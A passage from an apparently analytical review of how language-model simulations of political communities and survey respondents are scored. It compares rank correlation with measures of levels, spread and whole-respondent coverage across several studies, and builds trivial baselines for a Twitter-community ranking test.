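| "X is/are a" | 0.015 | 0.012 | 0.398 | 0.489 |
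| "X is/are the" | 0.063 | 0.093 | 0.453 | 0.498 |

(The 0.012 for untuned GPT-2 may be a misprint. The paper gives a Kendall's tau of 0.094 for the same case, and in nearly every other case in the study tau is closer to zero than Spearman's correlation.)

Most of the improvement in correlation comes from fine-tuning on a community's own tweets. With the best prompt, fine-tuning raises the correlation from 0.093 to 0.453, and message passing adds another 0.045. Kendall's tau is 0.349 with fine-tuning alone and 0.395 with message passing added. If there are few ties, the models put about 67% and 70% of the pairs of communities in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Jiang and colleagues' models, which were also copies of GPT-2 and used the same prompt and targets, got 97% of the comparisons between Democrats and Republicans right. The difference supports the claim that ranking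 is harder, though part of it comes from pairs of communities whose liberal shares are almost equal.

Untuned models were given only the persona of an independent who agrees with each party a stated percentage of the time, and they barely distinguished the communities. He and colleagues suggest that the models did not understand the description, since neither was trained to follow instructions. That seems likely, because GPT-3 Curie had done well in the two-group test with the much simpler prompt "As a Democrat, I think". The GPT-3 model here was the smaller Ada, and the researchers ran it only once because of the cost. These results are weak evidence about persona prompts in general.

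Message passing helped some targets more than others. The largest improvement was for Andrew Yang, whom Jiang and colleagues' Democratic and Republican models had both ranked surprisingly high. Yang's proposals attracted interest from both parties, as He and colleagues point out, so tweets from neighbouring communities may have added a wider range of views about him. The ranking got worse for illegal immigrants and for Hispanic people, possibly because the borrowed tweets obscured sharp differences of opinion between communities. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results, and among 30 targets a few will always move more than the rest.

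### A network with random connections

Message passing might help simply because each model sees tweets from outside its own community, regardless of which communities they come from. To check this, He and colleagues repeated the community ranking with a retweet network whose connection strengths they had assigned at random.

| Prompt | No borrowing | Random connections | Real retweet connections |
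|---|---|---|---|
| "X" | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.467 |
| "X is/are" | 0.418 | 0.458 | 0.487 |
| "X is/are a" | 0.398 | 0.442 | 0.489 |
| "X is/are the" | 0.453 | 0.512 | 0.498 |

The random control network did worse than the real one with three prompts and better with the fourth. The fourth prompt gave the best results elsewhere in the study, so the random network has the highest community ranking score in the paper, 0.512.

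Averaged over the four prompts, borrowing along real retweets raises the correlation by 0.069 and random borrowing raises it by 0.049, so about 70% of the improvement is available without knowing who retweets whom. These results support a weaker claim than the one He and colleagues make, which is that the retweet network plays a crucial role and random borrowing cannot replace it.

Random borrowing would help for two reasons. It gives each model more varied text, and it dilutes whatever sets a community apart other than its liberal share, which is the only thing the reference scores reflect and which borrowing leaves unchanged.

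### Results for ordering 30 targets

Target ranking went much worse:

| Prompt | GPT-3, untuned | GPT-2, untuned | GPT-2, fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with message passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "X" | -0.032 | -0.167 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| "X is/are" | -0.058 | -0.233 | 0.063 | 0.071 |
| "X is/are a" | -0.058 | -0.253 | 0.145 | 0.140 |
| "X is/are the" | -0.211 | -0.234 | 0.161 | 0.161 |

With the best prompt, the correlation is 0.161, with or without message passing. Kendall's tau is 0.106 for the version with message passing, so the models put roughly 55% of the 435 pairs of targets in the right order, about 23 more than guessing would.

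He and colleagues attribute the low scores to what the task requires. Ranking communities can succeed if the models pick up how communities differ from one another, whereas ranking targets requires a single model to capture how one community's feelings differ from target to target. This is even harder when the community rarely mentions a target, as with "Hispanic people" in the tweets Jiang and colleagues used.

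Message passing lets a model learn about a target from the communities its own community retweets, which He et al. present as one of its benefits. It should therefore have helped if rare mentions were the main problem, but the scores rose by at most 0.008, and with one prompt they fell. The rankings for communities 1, 3 and 5 improved noticeably, while the ranking for community 7, whose members mostly share CNN, got worse.

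Scores after fine-tuning also depend on where the model starts. Untuned GPT-2 scores close to zero in community ranking because it describes a target in much the same way whichever community it is meant to imitate. In target ranking its score is clearly negative with every prompt, which means that the attitudes it acquired in its original training are somewhat opposed to those in the survey. Fine-tuning then raises the correlation by 0.29 to 0.40, about as much as in community ranking. One interpretation is that the models learned a similar amount in both tasks but had to unlearn more in target ranking.

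Classifier errors may add to the difficulty. If the classifier misjudges text containing the word "illegal", the error cancels out when the ranking compares communities, as it does in the two-group test, but not when the ranking compares targets.

### Rankings with newer models

All of these results come from models of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 generation. He et al. chose GPT-2 because larger open models were trained on text written after the survey and could have picked up opinions from later events. They expected the method to work with larger models too, but didn't test it.

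No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated either task with a current model. Yeste and colleagues came closest to a target ranking, using OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. The model played 791 personas, defined by short biographies and moral or cultural values, and judged 1,075 anonymised posts by the leaders of Spain's three main parties. Each persona saw the same post without an author and then under each leader's name. The researchers scored support as 1, a neutral response as 0 and rejection as -1, and measured how much adding a leader's name changed the average score. The human data came from 48 monthly surveys by Spain's Centre for Sociological Research.

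| Group | Model: Sánchez | Model: Feijóo | Model: Abascal | Survey: Sánchez | Survey: Feijóo | Survey: Abascal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | -0.047 | -0.116 | -0.288 | 6.23 | 2.83 | 1.40 |
| Centre | -0.123 | -0.121 | -0.195 | 3.19 | 4.26 | 2.82 |
| Right | -0.129 | -0.049 | -0.072 | 2.33 | 5.82 | 5.43 |

The order of the three leaders is the same on both sides in every group. In the centre, however, the model separates Feijóo from Sánchez by only 0.002, effectively a tie. Three leaders are also easy to rank, and Yeste and colleagues note that broad knowledge of the Spanish political spectrum might be enough to do it correctly.

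In the month-by-month comparison, the survey order among right-wing respondents matched the model's in every month up to December 2024 but in only four of the 20 surveys since, as Abascal caught up with Feijóo. The model's knowledge ends in June 2024. A target ranking can evidently go out of date within months, so a low score may mean that opinion has changed since the model was trained.

*Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) uses a longer list of targets. It compares how people and language models rank policy proposals in Chile, France and Brazil. Each ranking is based on scores that a statistical model calculates from choices between two proposals at a time. Spearman's correlation between the human and language model rankings ranged from 0.37 to 0.69 in Chile, from 0.52 to 0.82 in France and from 0.13 to 0.67 in Brazil,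 depending on the language model (Gemma, Qwen or Ministral). Most of these values are far above 0.161. But the higher correlations cannot be attributed to newer models alone, because a country is a different kind of community from a cluster of Twitter users, and the models chose between proposals directly instead of completing phrases.

Results are much lower for small communities. In *CommunityBench*, Lin and Wei (2026) gave 17 models a description of a Reddit community, a post and about four comments, and asked how the community's approval would divide among the comments. The best model, Grok-4, reached an average Kendall's tau of 0.168, which means it put about 58% of pairs in the right order. In another task, the models saw how approval had divided and had to pick the community from a list, and GPT-4o was right 84% of the time. Models recognised a community more easily than they ordered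 its preferences, which resembles the gap between the two-group test and target ranking. The comparison is loose, because the subject of a post may reveal the community, and because Reddit votes also depend on things like how early a comment appeared.

The nearest equivalent for community ranking is *Handle with CARE*, which ranks 207 Reddit forums by their average attitude to news about COVID-19 and correlates that order with the order in simulated comments. The forums reacted to different articles, so the target is a broad subject rather than one person or group. This is the ranking that improved so much when the prompt to Gemini 3.1 Pro named the forum. Knowing a forum's usual attitude helps a model much less with predicting which news its members will welcome. When the study ranked individual posts by how favourable the reactions were, naming the forum raised the correlation only from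 0.13 to 0.34, while using the most upvoted real comment as the prediction gave 0.57.

### How later studies score community models

Most later work on imitating communities, including work by the same research group, doesn't use rankings. Zihao He also led *COMMUNITY-CROSS-INSTRUCT*, which replaced GPT-2 with Llama-3.1 and GPT-3.5. The paper gives two reasons for the change: a GPT-2 trained on raw posts can only continue text and cannot answer a survey question, and raw posts contain a lot of irrelevant material.

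The method first sorts posts from several forums by topic. GPT-4o then reads samples of 50 posts per forum on one topic, with instructions to rely only on those posts. It writes open-ended questions for fine-tuning and multiple-choice questions for testing, each with an answer for every community. The fine-tuned model answers each test question 20 times, and its most frequent choice counts as correct if it matches GPT-4o's answer for that community. The paper calls those answers "semi-ground truths" and reports a check by human annotators.

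On five political forums, the fine-tuned Llama model averaged 60.2%, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. An untuned Llama told to answer like members of the forum averaged 61.6%, and combining the two methods gave 63.0%. Fine-tuning had a clearer advantage for GPT-3.5 (58.8% against 51.2%), but the advantage disappeared when the test covered topics absent from the training questions (62.6% against 64.2%). The fine-tuned models' scores may be too high because GPT-4o wrote both the training answers and the test answers, as the researchers acknowledge.

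*STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to 30 pairs of contrasting forums, such as one for parents and one for people who don't want children. The best of 13 models chose the right answer about 65% of the time, compared with 81% for human experts. Pairing opposed forums brings back some of the two-sidedness that He and colleagues had criticised, although the benchmark scores each forum separately.

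Other studies compare the writing itself. *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment* evaluates models of dieting communities by the authenticity, emotional tone and toxicity of the text they generate. In *Community-Aligned Behavior Under Uncertainty*, Gerard, Chang and Volkova (2025) sorted reactions to news events into types, such as disputing a report or demanding evidence, and measured how much the model's mix of types differed from the community's. Their communities included liberal and conservative Twitter users during the 2024 election.

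These alternatives weaken the argument from scales. That argument was compelling for GPT-2, which could only produce text for a sentiment classifier to score. A current model can answer the thermometer question directly with a number from 0 to 100. Yeste and colleagues propose the equivalent for their own study, which is to ask the personas the survey's question about the leaders so that personas and survey respondents use the same scale.

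## The case that getting the order right is not enough

Researchers who test simulated survey respondents usually want to use them as they would a survey, to estimate what share of the public agrees with a statement, how far apart two groups are, or which opinions tend to go together in one person. Rank correlation measures none of these. A model can get a perfect score even if it gives all members of a community the same answer.

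### Right order, wrong temperature

Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, examine how far companies can rely on simulated customers, and one of their test cases is political. It compares the ratings of 2,286 people who took the ANES survey in 2016 with ratings from three language models that played people with the same profiles. These are the averages for the Republican Party, in degrees:

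| Source | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real respondents | 24.0 | 40.6 | 66.1 | |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.3 | 46.5 | 86.2 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4 | 36.2 | 53.2 | 81.9 | 13.5 |
| Falcon-40B | 25.0 | 32.7 | 54.4 | 6.9 |

The mean absolute error is the average size of a model's errors, regardless of direction. All three models put the groups in the same order as the real respondents' answers do, so the Spearman correlation between every pair of models is 1.0. A perfect order is easy to get with only three groups. But the models also order the two parties correctly within each group, so they would pass both community ranking and target ranking on these data.

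GPT-4 ranks independents' ratings of the two parties in the right order but gets the levels wrong. Its simulated independents rate the Republican Party 53.2 and the Democratic Party 56.6, both above 50, the warm side of the scale. Real independents rated them 40.6 and 42.2. A researcher relying on GPT-4 would correctly report that independents slightly prefer the Democrats, but would wrongly add that they like both parties.

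Spearman correlation gives Falcon-40B, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the same score, but which model is best depends on what the researcher needs. Falcon-40B has the smallest average error, but it puts Republicans only 29 degrees above Democrats in their feelings about the Republican Party, when the real gap is 42. GPT-4 has the largest average error but nearly the right gap, 46 degrees, because it overestimates all three groups' warmth toward the party by similar amounts. GPT-3.5 exaggerates the gap to 67 degrees.

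Tigre and Souto do use rank correlation, as a cheap screening test. They have several models rank the same subgroups and compare the rankings with one another, which requires no human data. If any two models correlate below 0.50, they advise abandoning the simulation. A correlation above 0.80 only earns it a comparison with real people's answers. (They describe these thresholds as working defaults, and nothing in their experiments validates them.)

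The simulated ratings come from an earlier critique, *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* by Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024). It followed a more optimistic study, *Out of One, Many* by Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023), in which GPT-3 simulated respondents with real demographic profiles. According to Tigre and Souto's summary of that 2023 study, the simulated answers correlated with real ones at 0.90 to 0.94 overall, but at only about 0.02 among independents in 2020.

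Bisbee and colleagues found that people with the same profile varied much less in the simulated data than in the real survey. They also fitted the same regressions to both datasets to see how characteristics such as age relate to attitudes. Of the coefficients, 48% differed significantly between the two datasets, and 32% of those, or about 15% of all the coefficients, had the opposite sign. These sign reversals are also errors of order, but a ranking of three party groups cannot reveal them.

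### Ranking 340 people by their views on vaccines

Rank correlation can also compare individuals. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, gave three models the sex, age, education, income, religion and party of 340 people who took the 2022 General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. The models then predicted each person's answers to two questions about vaccines. One question was whether vaccines are safe, with five options from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree".

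As a benchmark, Huang and Lee fitted an ordered logit, a standard regression for answers that have a natural order, to the same six characteristics. They scored it only on people they had left out of the fitting. The results for vaccine safety were:

| Predictor | Spearman correlation | Wasserstein distance | Variance relative to real answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered logit | 0.352 | 0.16 | 0.71 |
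| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.386 | 0.56 | 1.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.278 | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.242 | 0.67 | 0.26 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the highest rank correlation, though its lead over the regression is well within sampling error. But its predictions were off by 0.97 points on average, compared with 0.70 for the regression. It predicted that 34% of these people would disagree that vaccines are safe, when only 4% did.

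Most of the excess error is for Republicans, where Claude's average error was 1.62 points, compared with 0.60 for Democrats. In the real answers, Republicans were less convinced than Democrats by 0.64 points on average, so a model that makes them far more sceptical still gets the direction right. This exaggeration has little effect on the ranking but makes the levels much less accurate.

The *Wasserstein distance* measures how well two distributions of answers match, regardless of who gave which answer. Imagine moving simulated respondents along the scale, one option at a time, until every option holds the same share of people as in the real survey. The distance is the smallest average number of steps per person that will do it. To calculate it, a researcher compares the share of people up to each option and adds up the differences. For GPT-5.4-mini, which predicted that everyone would agree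 or strongly agree, this gives:

| Answers up to and including | Real respondents | GPT-5.4-mini | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 35.9% | 68% | 32.1 |
| Agree | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Neither | 95.9% | 100% | 4.1 |
| Disagree | 99.1% | 100% | 0.9 |

The differences add up to 66.8 percentage points, so the average respondent has to move 0.67 steps.

A correct average does not guarantee a small distance. Gemini 3 Flash's average prediction was only 0.05 points off, but it put 63% of people in a single category, and its distance was 0.38. All three models predicted the neutral option for at most 5% of people, although about a quarter of respondents chose it. Huang and Lee suggest that some people pick this option because they have no opinion, whereas a model infers one from their profile. If so, the simulation assigns these people attitudes they don't hold, and an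 average for a whole community would hide this error.

Choosing a prompt by its rank correlation can make the distribution worse. The other question asked how much confidence people had in the federal government's oversight of vaccine safety. When Huang and Lee rewrote the prompt as a formal survey record, Claude's Spearman correlation on this question rose from 0.380 to 0.476, but its Wasserstein distance also rose, by 0.038. That increase is small and narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of comparisons, though a similar increase, averaged over three positions of party in the profile, remained significant. But across models and questions, 15 of the 17 changes in distance that Huang and Lee could distinguish from zero were improvements.

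### When party explains too much

Political simulations often exaggerate how much party determines people's opinions. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* measures this on three American surveys, using simple personas that state a person's demographics, party and ideology. Party explained between 2.5 and 7.6 times as much of the variation in the simulated answers as in the human ones. One of the surveys asked 14 questions about climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. On it, the three models compare with real people as follows, where 1 would be a perfect match:

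| Simulated value divided by human value | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation explained by party | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |
| Gap between the parties | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Spread within a party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Correlation between unrelated issues | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |

GPT-6.1-Sol, the most capable of the three models, is the furthest from real people on every measure. Its simulated Democrats differ from one another less than half as much as real Democrats do, and its respondents' views on climate predict their views on veterans' care far better than real people's do. The comparison is not quite even, because GPT-6.1-Sol answered all 14 questions for a person at once, which may have encouraged consistent answers, and the researchers tested it only on this survey. Still, there is no sign that more capable models avoid the problem.

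For Falcon-40B, Tigre and Souto calculated how much a person's real rating rises for each extra degree in the simulated one. This slope should be about 1 if the model simulates individuals well. It ranged from 0.61 to 0.98 within age groups, but only from -0.004 to 0.274 within party groups. Each age group contains both Democrats and Republicans, so a model can do fairly well there by using only a person's party. Among Democrats alone, Falcon-40B's ratings were of little use in predicting who was warmer toward either party.

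A model that exaggerates the gap between Democrats and Republicans can still do very well on orderings that depend on party. Widening the gap never changes which of them is warmer, and it makes the order less likely to flip through sampling noise. The same is true of the communities that He and colleagues ranked, because their reference scores depend only on their liberal share. Suppose a model had liberals rate Joe Biden 100 and conservatives rate him 0. A community that is 77% liberal would still rank above one that is 30% liberal, but their scores would be 77 and 30 instead of the reference 56.8 and 37.0.

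Target ranking would detect some of this. In the 2020 ANES averages, Democrats rate White people 71.25 and Biden 66.50. If a model widened every gap between the parties by half, keeping the midpoint fixed, its Democrats would give White people 69.8 and Biden 77.0. All 30 answers in the two-group test would still be correct, but the Democrats' ranking would wrongly put Biden above White people. Target ranking would not detect the lack of variety among Democrats, because it uses only their average.

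### Links between answers, and whole respondents

Rank correlation can even be highest for the model with the largest errors. Lee and Wang (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, gave models a real person's answers to one psychological questionnaire and had them answer a different one as that person. They did this for 40 people on each of 139 pairs of questionnaires, then compared the resulting correlation between each pair with the correlation among 2,058 real people.

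| Model | Spearman correlation across the 139 pairs | Average miss in the size of a correlation | Correlation with the same person's real scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.671 | 0.316 | 0.203 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.640 | 0.194 | 0.152 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.628 | 0.276 | 0.210 |

Llama 3.1 was the best of the three models at ranking which questionnaires are more closely related, but its estimates of how closely they are related were the least accurate. Some of each model's error is noise, since with 40 people chance alone would produce an average error of about 0.13. That would account for most of Qwen's error but leave much of Llama's unexplained. All three models were poor at matching individuals, although Llama's average correlation with people's real scores rose to 0.424 when it saw their answers to 14 questionnaires instead of one. The questionnaires measure traits such as conscientiousness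 and empathy, so these results may not carry over to political attitudes.

A stricter test looks at all of a person's answers together. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, treated each respondent as a list of answers to 100 questions and measured how far each real person was from the most similar simulated one. Each comparison used 100 real and 100 simulated people from a group that shared characteristics such as sex and age.

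Their measure, the *respondent coverage gap*, starts with the distance from each real person to the nearest simulated one and takes the value that 95% of people fall within. It then divides this by the same value for the distance from each real person to the nearest other real person. A result of 1 means that the simulation is as good as a fresh sample of humans. A higher number means that it has nobody resembling some of the real respondents. They tested six language models on American respondents to the World Values Survey and on the 2024 ANES survey:

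| Source of the simulated respondents | World Values Survey | ANES 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| A separate sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Each answer drawn independently | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| Language models, each question corrected | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |

The third row comes from a crude method that builds each "respondent" by drawing every answer at random from the real answers to that question. It ignores the respondent's other answers, so the same respondent can give a socialist answer to one question and favor lower taxes on the next. Every language model covered the real respondents less well than this method did. The Gaussian copula, a statistical model that also reproduces how strongly each pair of answers is correlated, did much better. Kumagae and Kaneko present both methods as reference points because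 they fitted them to the real respondents in the test, which gave the methods an unfair advantage.

The models fail in different ways. Llama-3.3-70B's simulated people all resemble real respondents, but they cluster around typical ones and leave out the unusual ones. On ANES, GPT-5.4-nano, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20b produced some people unlike anyone in the human sample. Simulating more people improves the scores only slowly. With 10,000 simulated respondents for every 100 real ones, the three open models Kumagae and Kaneko tested at this size still scored between 1.09 and 1.13 on the World Values Survey, while independent draws reached 1.00.

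### When order is enough

For some questions, getting the order right is enough. A campaign that can afford to canvass three of 20 communities wants the three warmest toward its candidate, and it makes the same choice whether the warmest scores 60 or 80. Political scientists who ask whether one party's voters are warmer toward labor unions than the other's are also asking about order. Where the model's scores are averages of tweet sentiment, a test of levels would be hard to interpret anyway.

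If the campaign also wants to know whether those three communities like the candidate at all, it needs levels of support as well as a ranking. When a model ranks groups perfectly, some increasing function always converts its scores into the human ones, and a few human answers may be enough to estimate that function and so recover the levels.

The party thermometers allow a rough check. For each model, one can fit the straight line that best converts its three average ratings of the Democratic Party into the human averages, then use that line to convert its ratings of the Republican Party.

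| Model | Error before conversion (degrees) | Error after conversion (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.2 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4 | 13.5 | 1.5 |
| Falcon-40B | 6.9 | 4.9 |

GPT-4's ratings mostly need lowering by about 13 degrees, and once corrected, GPT-4 goes from the worst of the three models to the best. GPT-3.5's ratings are too far apart and Falcon-40B's are too close together. This is an easy test, because the groups are the same and people's feelings about the two parties are nearly mirror images. Even so, it supports the reply to the critics, which is that a large error in the levels can be simple to correct, and a model with a large error may be more useful than one with a small error.

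The correction's accuracy depends on why some human ratings are missing. Tigre and Souto treated the 2,286 ANES respondents as a complete population, hid some of their ratings, and estimated the average from the remaining ratings and the model's predictions. When the chance of a missing rating depended only on recorded characteristics such as age, the estimates were off by less than 0.03 degrees on average. When it depended on the rating itself, as it would if people who dislike a party tend to skip the question, they were off by 5.3 to 5.7 degrees. A researcher cannot tell from the data which case applies, and so needs to know who declined to answer and have some reason to think that their feelings were not the cause.

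Correcting averages also leaves the pattern of answers within each group largely unchanged. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* adjusted the simulated answers to match the real distribution for each question within each party. This necessarily removed the excess gap between the parties. But Gemma's answers on unrelated issues were still 2.03 times as correlated as real people's, down from 2.80. For Qwen the figure fell from 1.73 to 1.21, partly because its simulated people answer inconsistently, which weakens every correlation. Kumagae and Kaneko's correction of each question similarly brought the models closer to the real respondents, but not as close as the copula. Recalibrating each question separately therefore isn't enough to estimate how many people favour both lower taxes and more spending on veterans.

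Corrections can also go out of date. When Huang and Lee repeated the same prompt one to two months later, the predicted distribution for vaccine safety had moved closer to the real one for GPT-5.4-mini and further away for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A correction for one kind of question may also not suit another. Tigre and Souto analysed simulated copies of individual people, all run on the same model. The copies' answers correlated with the real people's at 0.86 on whether to buy a product at a given price, but at only about 0.39 on a well-known puzzle in which many people misjudge a probability.

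Persuasion experiments need to measure the size of effects as well as their order. In one of the surveys used for the latent-predisposition personas, people read a news story about crime, terrorism, health care or the economy before giving their views on government spending. Qwen, with simple personas, reproduced the pattern of effects well (a correlation of 0.85), so it could help a campaign decide which messages to try first. But for views on the story's own topic, the simulated effect averaged 0.64 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 for the human respondents. A campaign that relied on the simulated effect would expect more than six times the actual persuasion.

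Human answers can also be used earlier, during training. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions of Public Opinions*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained models on SubPOP, a collection of survey results for many subgroups, to predict how a group's answers divide among the options. This targets levels and spread directly. It does less to capture how one person's answers to different questions are related, because the distribution for each question doesn't show which combinations of answers individuals gave.

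If nobody has polled an issue yet, researchers have no human answers for fitting a correction. They can reuse a correction from older issues and hope it applies, or they can forecast only the order, as Kozlowski and colleagues did for COVID-19 measures.

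## What a ranking test demands beyond a two-way label

The models' low scores seem to support the claim by He and colleagues that ranking is harder than the two-group test, but low scores can have several causes. The task may require knowledge that the models lack, or it may expose measurement errors that an easier comparison hides. The models may also do badly on a task where a one-sentence rule would do well, which makes the task look harder than it is. Such a rule is called a *trivial baseline*. It uses almost no knowledge of the communities or the targets, so its score shows how well a model could do on the test with that little knowledge.

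The calculations below are not from either original paper. They use the average ratings by Democrats and Republicans that Jiang and colleagues list for all 30 targets, again as substitutes for the liberal and conservative averages that He and colleagues used. The substitution matters most for targets that the two parties rate similarly, such as White people, because using the liberal and conservative averages could change which side is warmer.

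### Which errors cancel

Suppose that the true attitudes and the model's scores are on the same scale. A stance score then has four parts:

ŝᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ + aᵢ + bⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here ŝᵢⱼ is the model's score for community i and target j, and sᵢⱼ is the true attitude. The *community bias* aᵢ shifts all of one community's scores by the same amount. The *target bias* bⱼ shifts the scores for one target by the same amount in every community, as when a classifier reacts to the word "illegal". The term eᵢⱼ is everything else, including sampling noise.

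Community ranking compares two communities, i and k, on one target:

ŝᵢⱼ − ŝₖⱼ = (sᵢⱼ − sₖⱼ) + (aᵢ − aₖ) + noise

The target bias has dropped out. Target ranking compares two targets, j and m, within one community:

ŝᵢⱼ − ŝᵢₘ = (sᵢⱼ − sᵢₘ) + (bⱼ − bₘ) + noise

This time the community bias drops out and the target biases remain. The target biases still cannot affect the two-group test, for the same reason as in community ranking.

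Some invented scores show what this can do:

| Target | Democratic model | Republican model |
|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Black people | −0.3 | −0.4 |

The Democratic model has the higher score for both targets, so both labels are right. But it also ranks Biden above Black people, while the Democrats in the survey rate Black people 76 and Biden 66.5. If 0 degrees converts to -1 and 100 degrees to 1, the correct scores for Black people are 0.52 among Democrats and 0.33 among Republicans. The Democratic model's score is too low by 0.82 and the Republican model's by 0.73. These errors nearly cancel when the parties are compared, but they reverse the order of the two targets in the Democratic ranking. The Republican order is still correct because Republicans rate the two targets 42 degrees apart.

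A target bias can come from the classifier or from the language model. For example, GPT-2 may have kept a negative way of writing about a group from its original training, or it may have learned from tweets about discrimination to write sympathetic sentences in a negative tone.

Classifiers can react to the names in a text. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, put the names of 1,319 politicians into the same 450 sentences and asked seven language models to label the sentiment toward the politician. The name should not affect the answer, but it did for every model in all six languages they tested. The models gave more positive labels to politicians of the left and centre and more negative labels to those of the right and far right, and the larger models were more biased. Replacing the real names with invented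 ones made the labels more consistent and, in most cases, slightly more accurate.

He and colleagues used a smaller classifier built for tweets, so these results don't show how large that classifier's bias was. They do suggest an easy check, replacing each target with a neutral placeholder before classifying the completions. This would remove the classifier's share of the target bias but not the language model's.

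If a model matched the Democrats' real ratings of the 16 people but rated all 14 groups and institutions 25 degrees too low, this target bias would reduce the Spearman correlation of its target ranking from 1 to 0.65. If the same error affected both parties, all 30 labels and every ranking of communities would still be right. If the bias put every group below every person, the correlation would fall to 0.19, close to the 0.16 that the best models achieved. That would take an error of almost 60 degrees, so target bias probably doesn't fully explain the models' low correlations. Scoring people and groups separately would show whether something like it contributed.

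Community biases are hard to recognise. The Republican model's general negativity could be one, but the survey's Republicans are also colder toward the list as a whole. They give the 30 targets an average of 41.7 degrees, compared with 54.0 among Democrats, because the list includes so many Democratic politicians. Subtracting each model's average score from all its ratings would remove any community bias, but also this genuine difference.

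### One direction for each target

Rearranging the formula for a community's reference score, where rᵢ is its liberal share, gives

sᵢⱼ = conⱼ + rᵢ(libⱼ − conⱼ)

With the party averages, Biden's score is 24.40 + 42.10rᵢ and Donald Trump's is 77.83 − 60.17rᵢ. A higher liberal share raises Biden's score and lowers Trump's. So for every target, the correct order of the 20 communities is either the order of their liberal shares or the reverse.

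Pairing the communities gives 190 pairs, and comparing each pair on 30 targets gives 5,700 comparisons. All the right answers follow from one list of liberal shares and a direction for each of the 30 targets. The liberal shares come from a classifier of Twitter users. The survey supplies only the directions, as it does for the two-group test.

If a rule uses the exact liberal shares, each target with the right label has a correlation of 1 and each target with the wrong label has a correlation of -1. The community ranking score is then the number of right labels minus the number of wrong ones, divided by 30. With 28 right labels, for example, it is (28 − 2)/30, or 0.87. Several rules compare with the models as follows:

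| Rule or model | Community ranking score |
|---|---|
| All 30 labels and the exact liberal shares | 1.00 |
| 28 of the 30 labels and the exact liberal shares | 0.87 |
| All 30 labels, communities in two tiers with random order inside each | 0.74 |
| "More liberal communities like everything more" | 0.40 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2, four prompts | 0.398–0.453 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 with message passing, four prompts | 0.467–0.498 |

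The rule that more liberal communities like every target more is right about the 21 targets that Democrats favour and wrong about the other nine, so it scores (21 − 9)/30 = 0.4 without using any knowledge of the targets. Fine-tuned GPT-2 scores about the same with three of the four prompts and only slightly better with the fourth.

The most that any method can score is 0.40 if it puts the communities in the same order for every target. A model that produced more negative text for conservative communities, whatever the subject, could approach that score without having learned anything about Biden or labor unions. Scores above 0.40 are therefore evidence that the models distinguish between targets, but the evidence is weak for fine-tuning alone. If liberals were warmer than conservatives toward just one of the nine targets that Republicans favour, the limit would rise to 0.47, above all four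 scores for fine-tuning alone. Message passing would still score clearly above the limit with three prompts.

An average of about 0.45 could arise in two ways. The models might have the direction right for every target but order the communities poorly, or they might order the communities perfectly but reverse the direction for about eight targets. The first is probably closer to the truth, since Jiang and colleagues' models usually had 29 of the 30 directions right. The correlations for all 30 targets would help to show which it is. If a general tendency toward negative text produced the scores, the correlations for targets such as Trump and big business would be strongly negative. He and colleagues chart the individual correlations only for the ten targets that message passing changed most.

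Unlike the two-group test, the ranking test requires a model to order the communities between the most conservative and the most liberal. The hardest part is separating similar ones. Ten of the 20 communities have liberal shares between 83% and 96%, and two of them are tied at 83%. On a typical target the parties are about 29 degrees apart, so neighbours among these ten differ by about 0.4 degrees on average, or 0.008 on the sentiment scale. With 1,000 completions per community, the sampling noise in the difference between two stance scores is about 0.035. Even a perfect model would need about 18 times as many completions to bring the noise down to the size of the gap. These would be easy to generate, but they would not correct errors in the reference order, and the user classifier could easily be off by a percentage point or two.

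These fine distinctions have little effect on the score, though. A model that put the ten similar communities in random order but got everything else right would still score about 0.88. The two-tier rule in the table only separates the 11 communities that are at least 77% liberal from the other nine, and it still scores 0.74. So the similar communities explain why a perfect score is out of reach, but they can't explain scores near 0.45. The models must also have misplaced communities that differ a lot, gotten some directions wrong, or both. The eight politically mixed communities, which wrote so few of the tweets, are the most likely to be misplaced.

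### Two parties, two lists of targets

Target ranking uses much more of the survey than the directions alone, because the order within a community depends on the actual ratings. For example, it depends on whether Democrats rate labor unions more warmly than socialists, and on how much the Republican ratings in the mixture shift the order.

The two parties' lists are also almost unrelated. When the 30 targets are ranked by each party's ratings, the squared differences in rank add up to 4,942, and the Spearman correlation is

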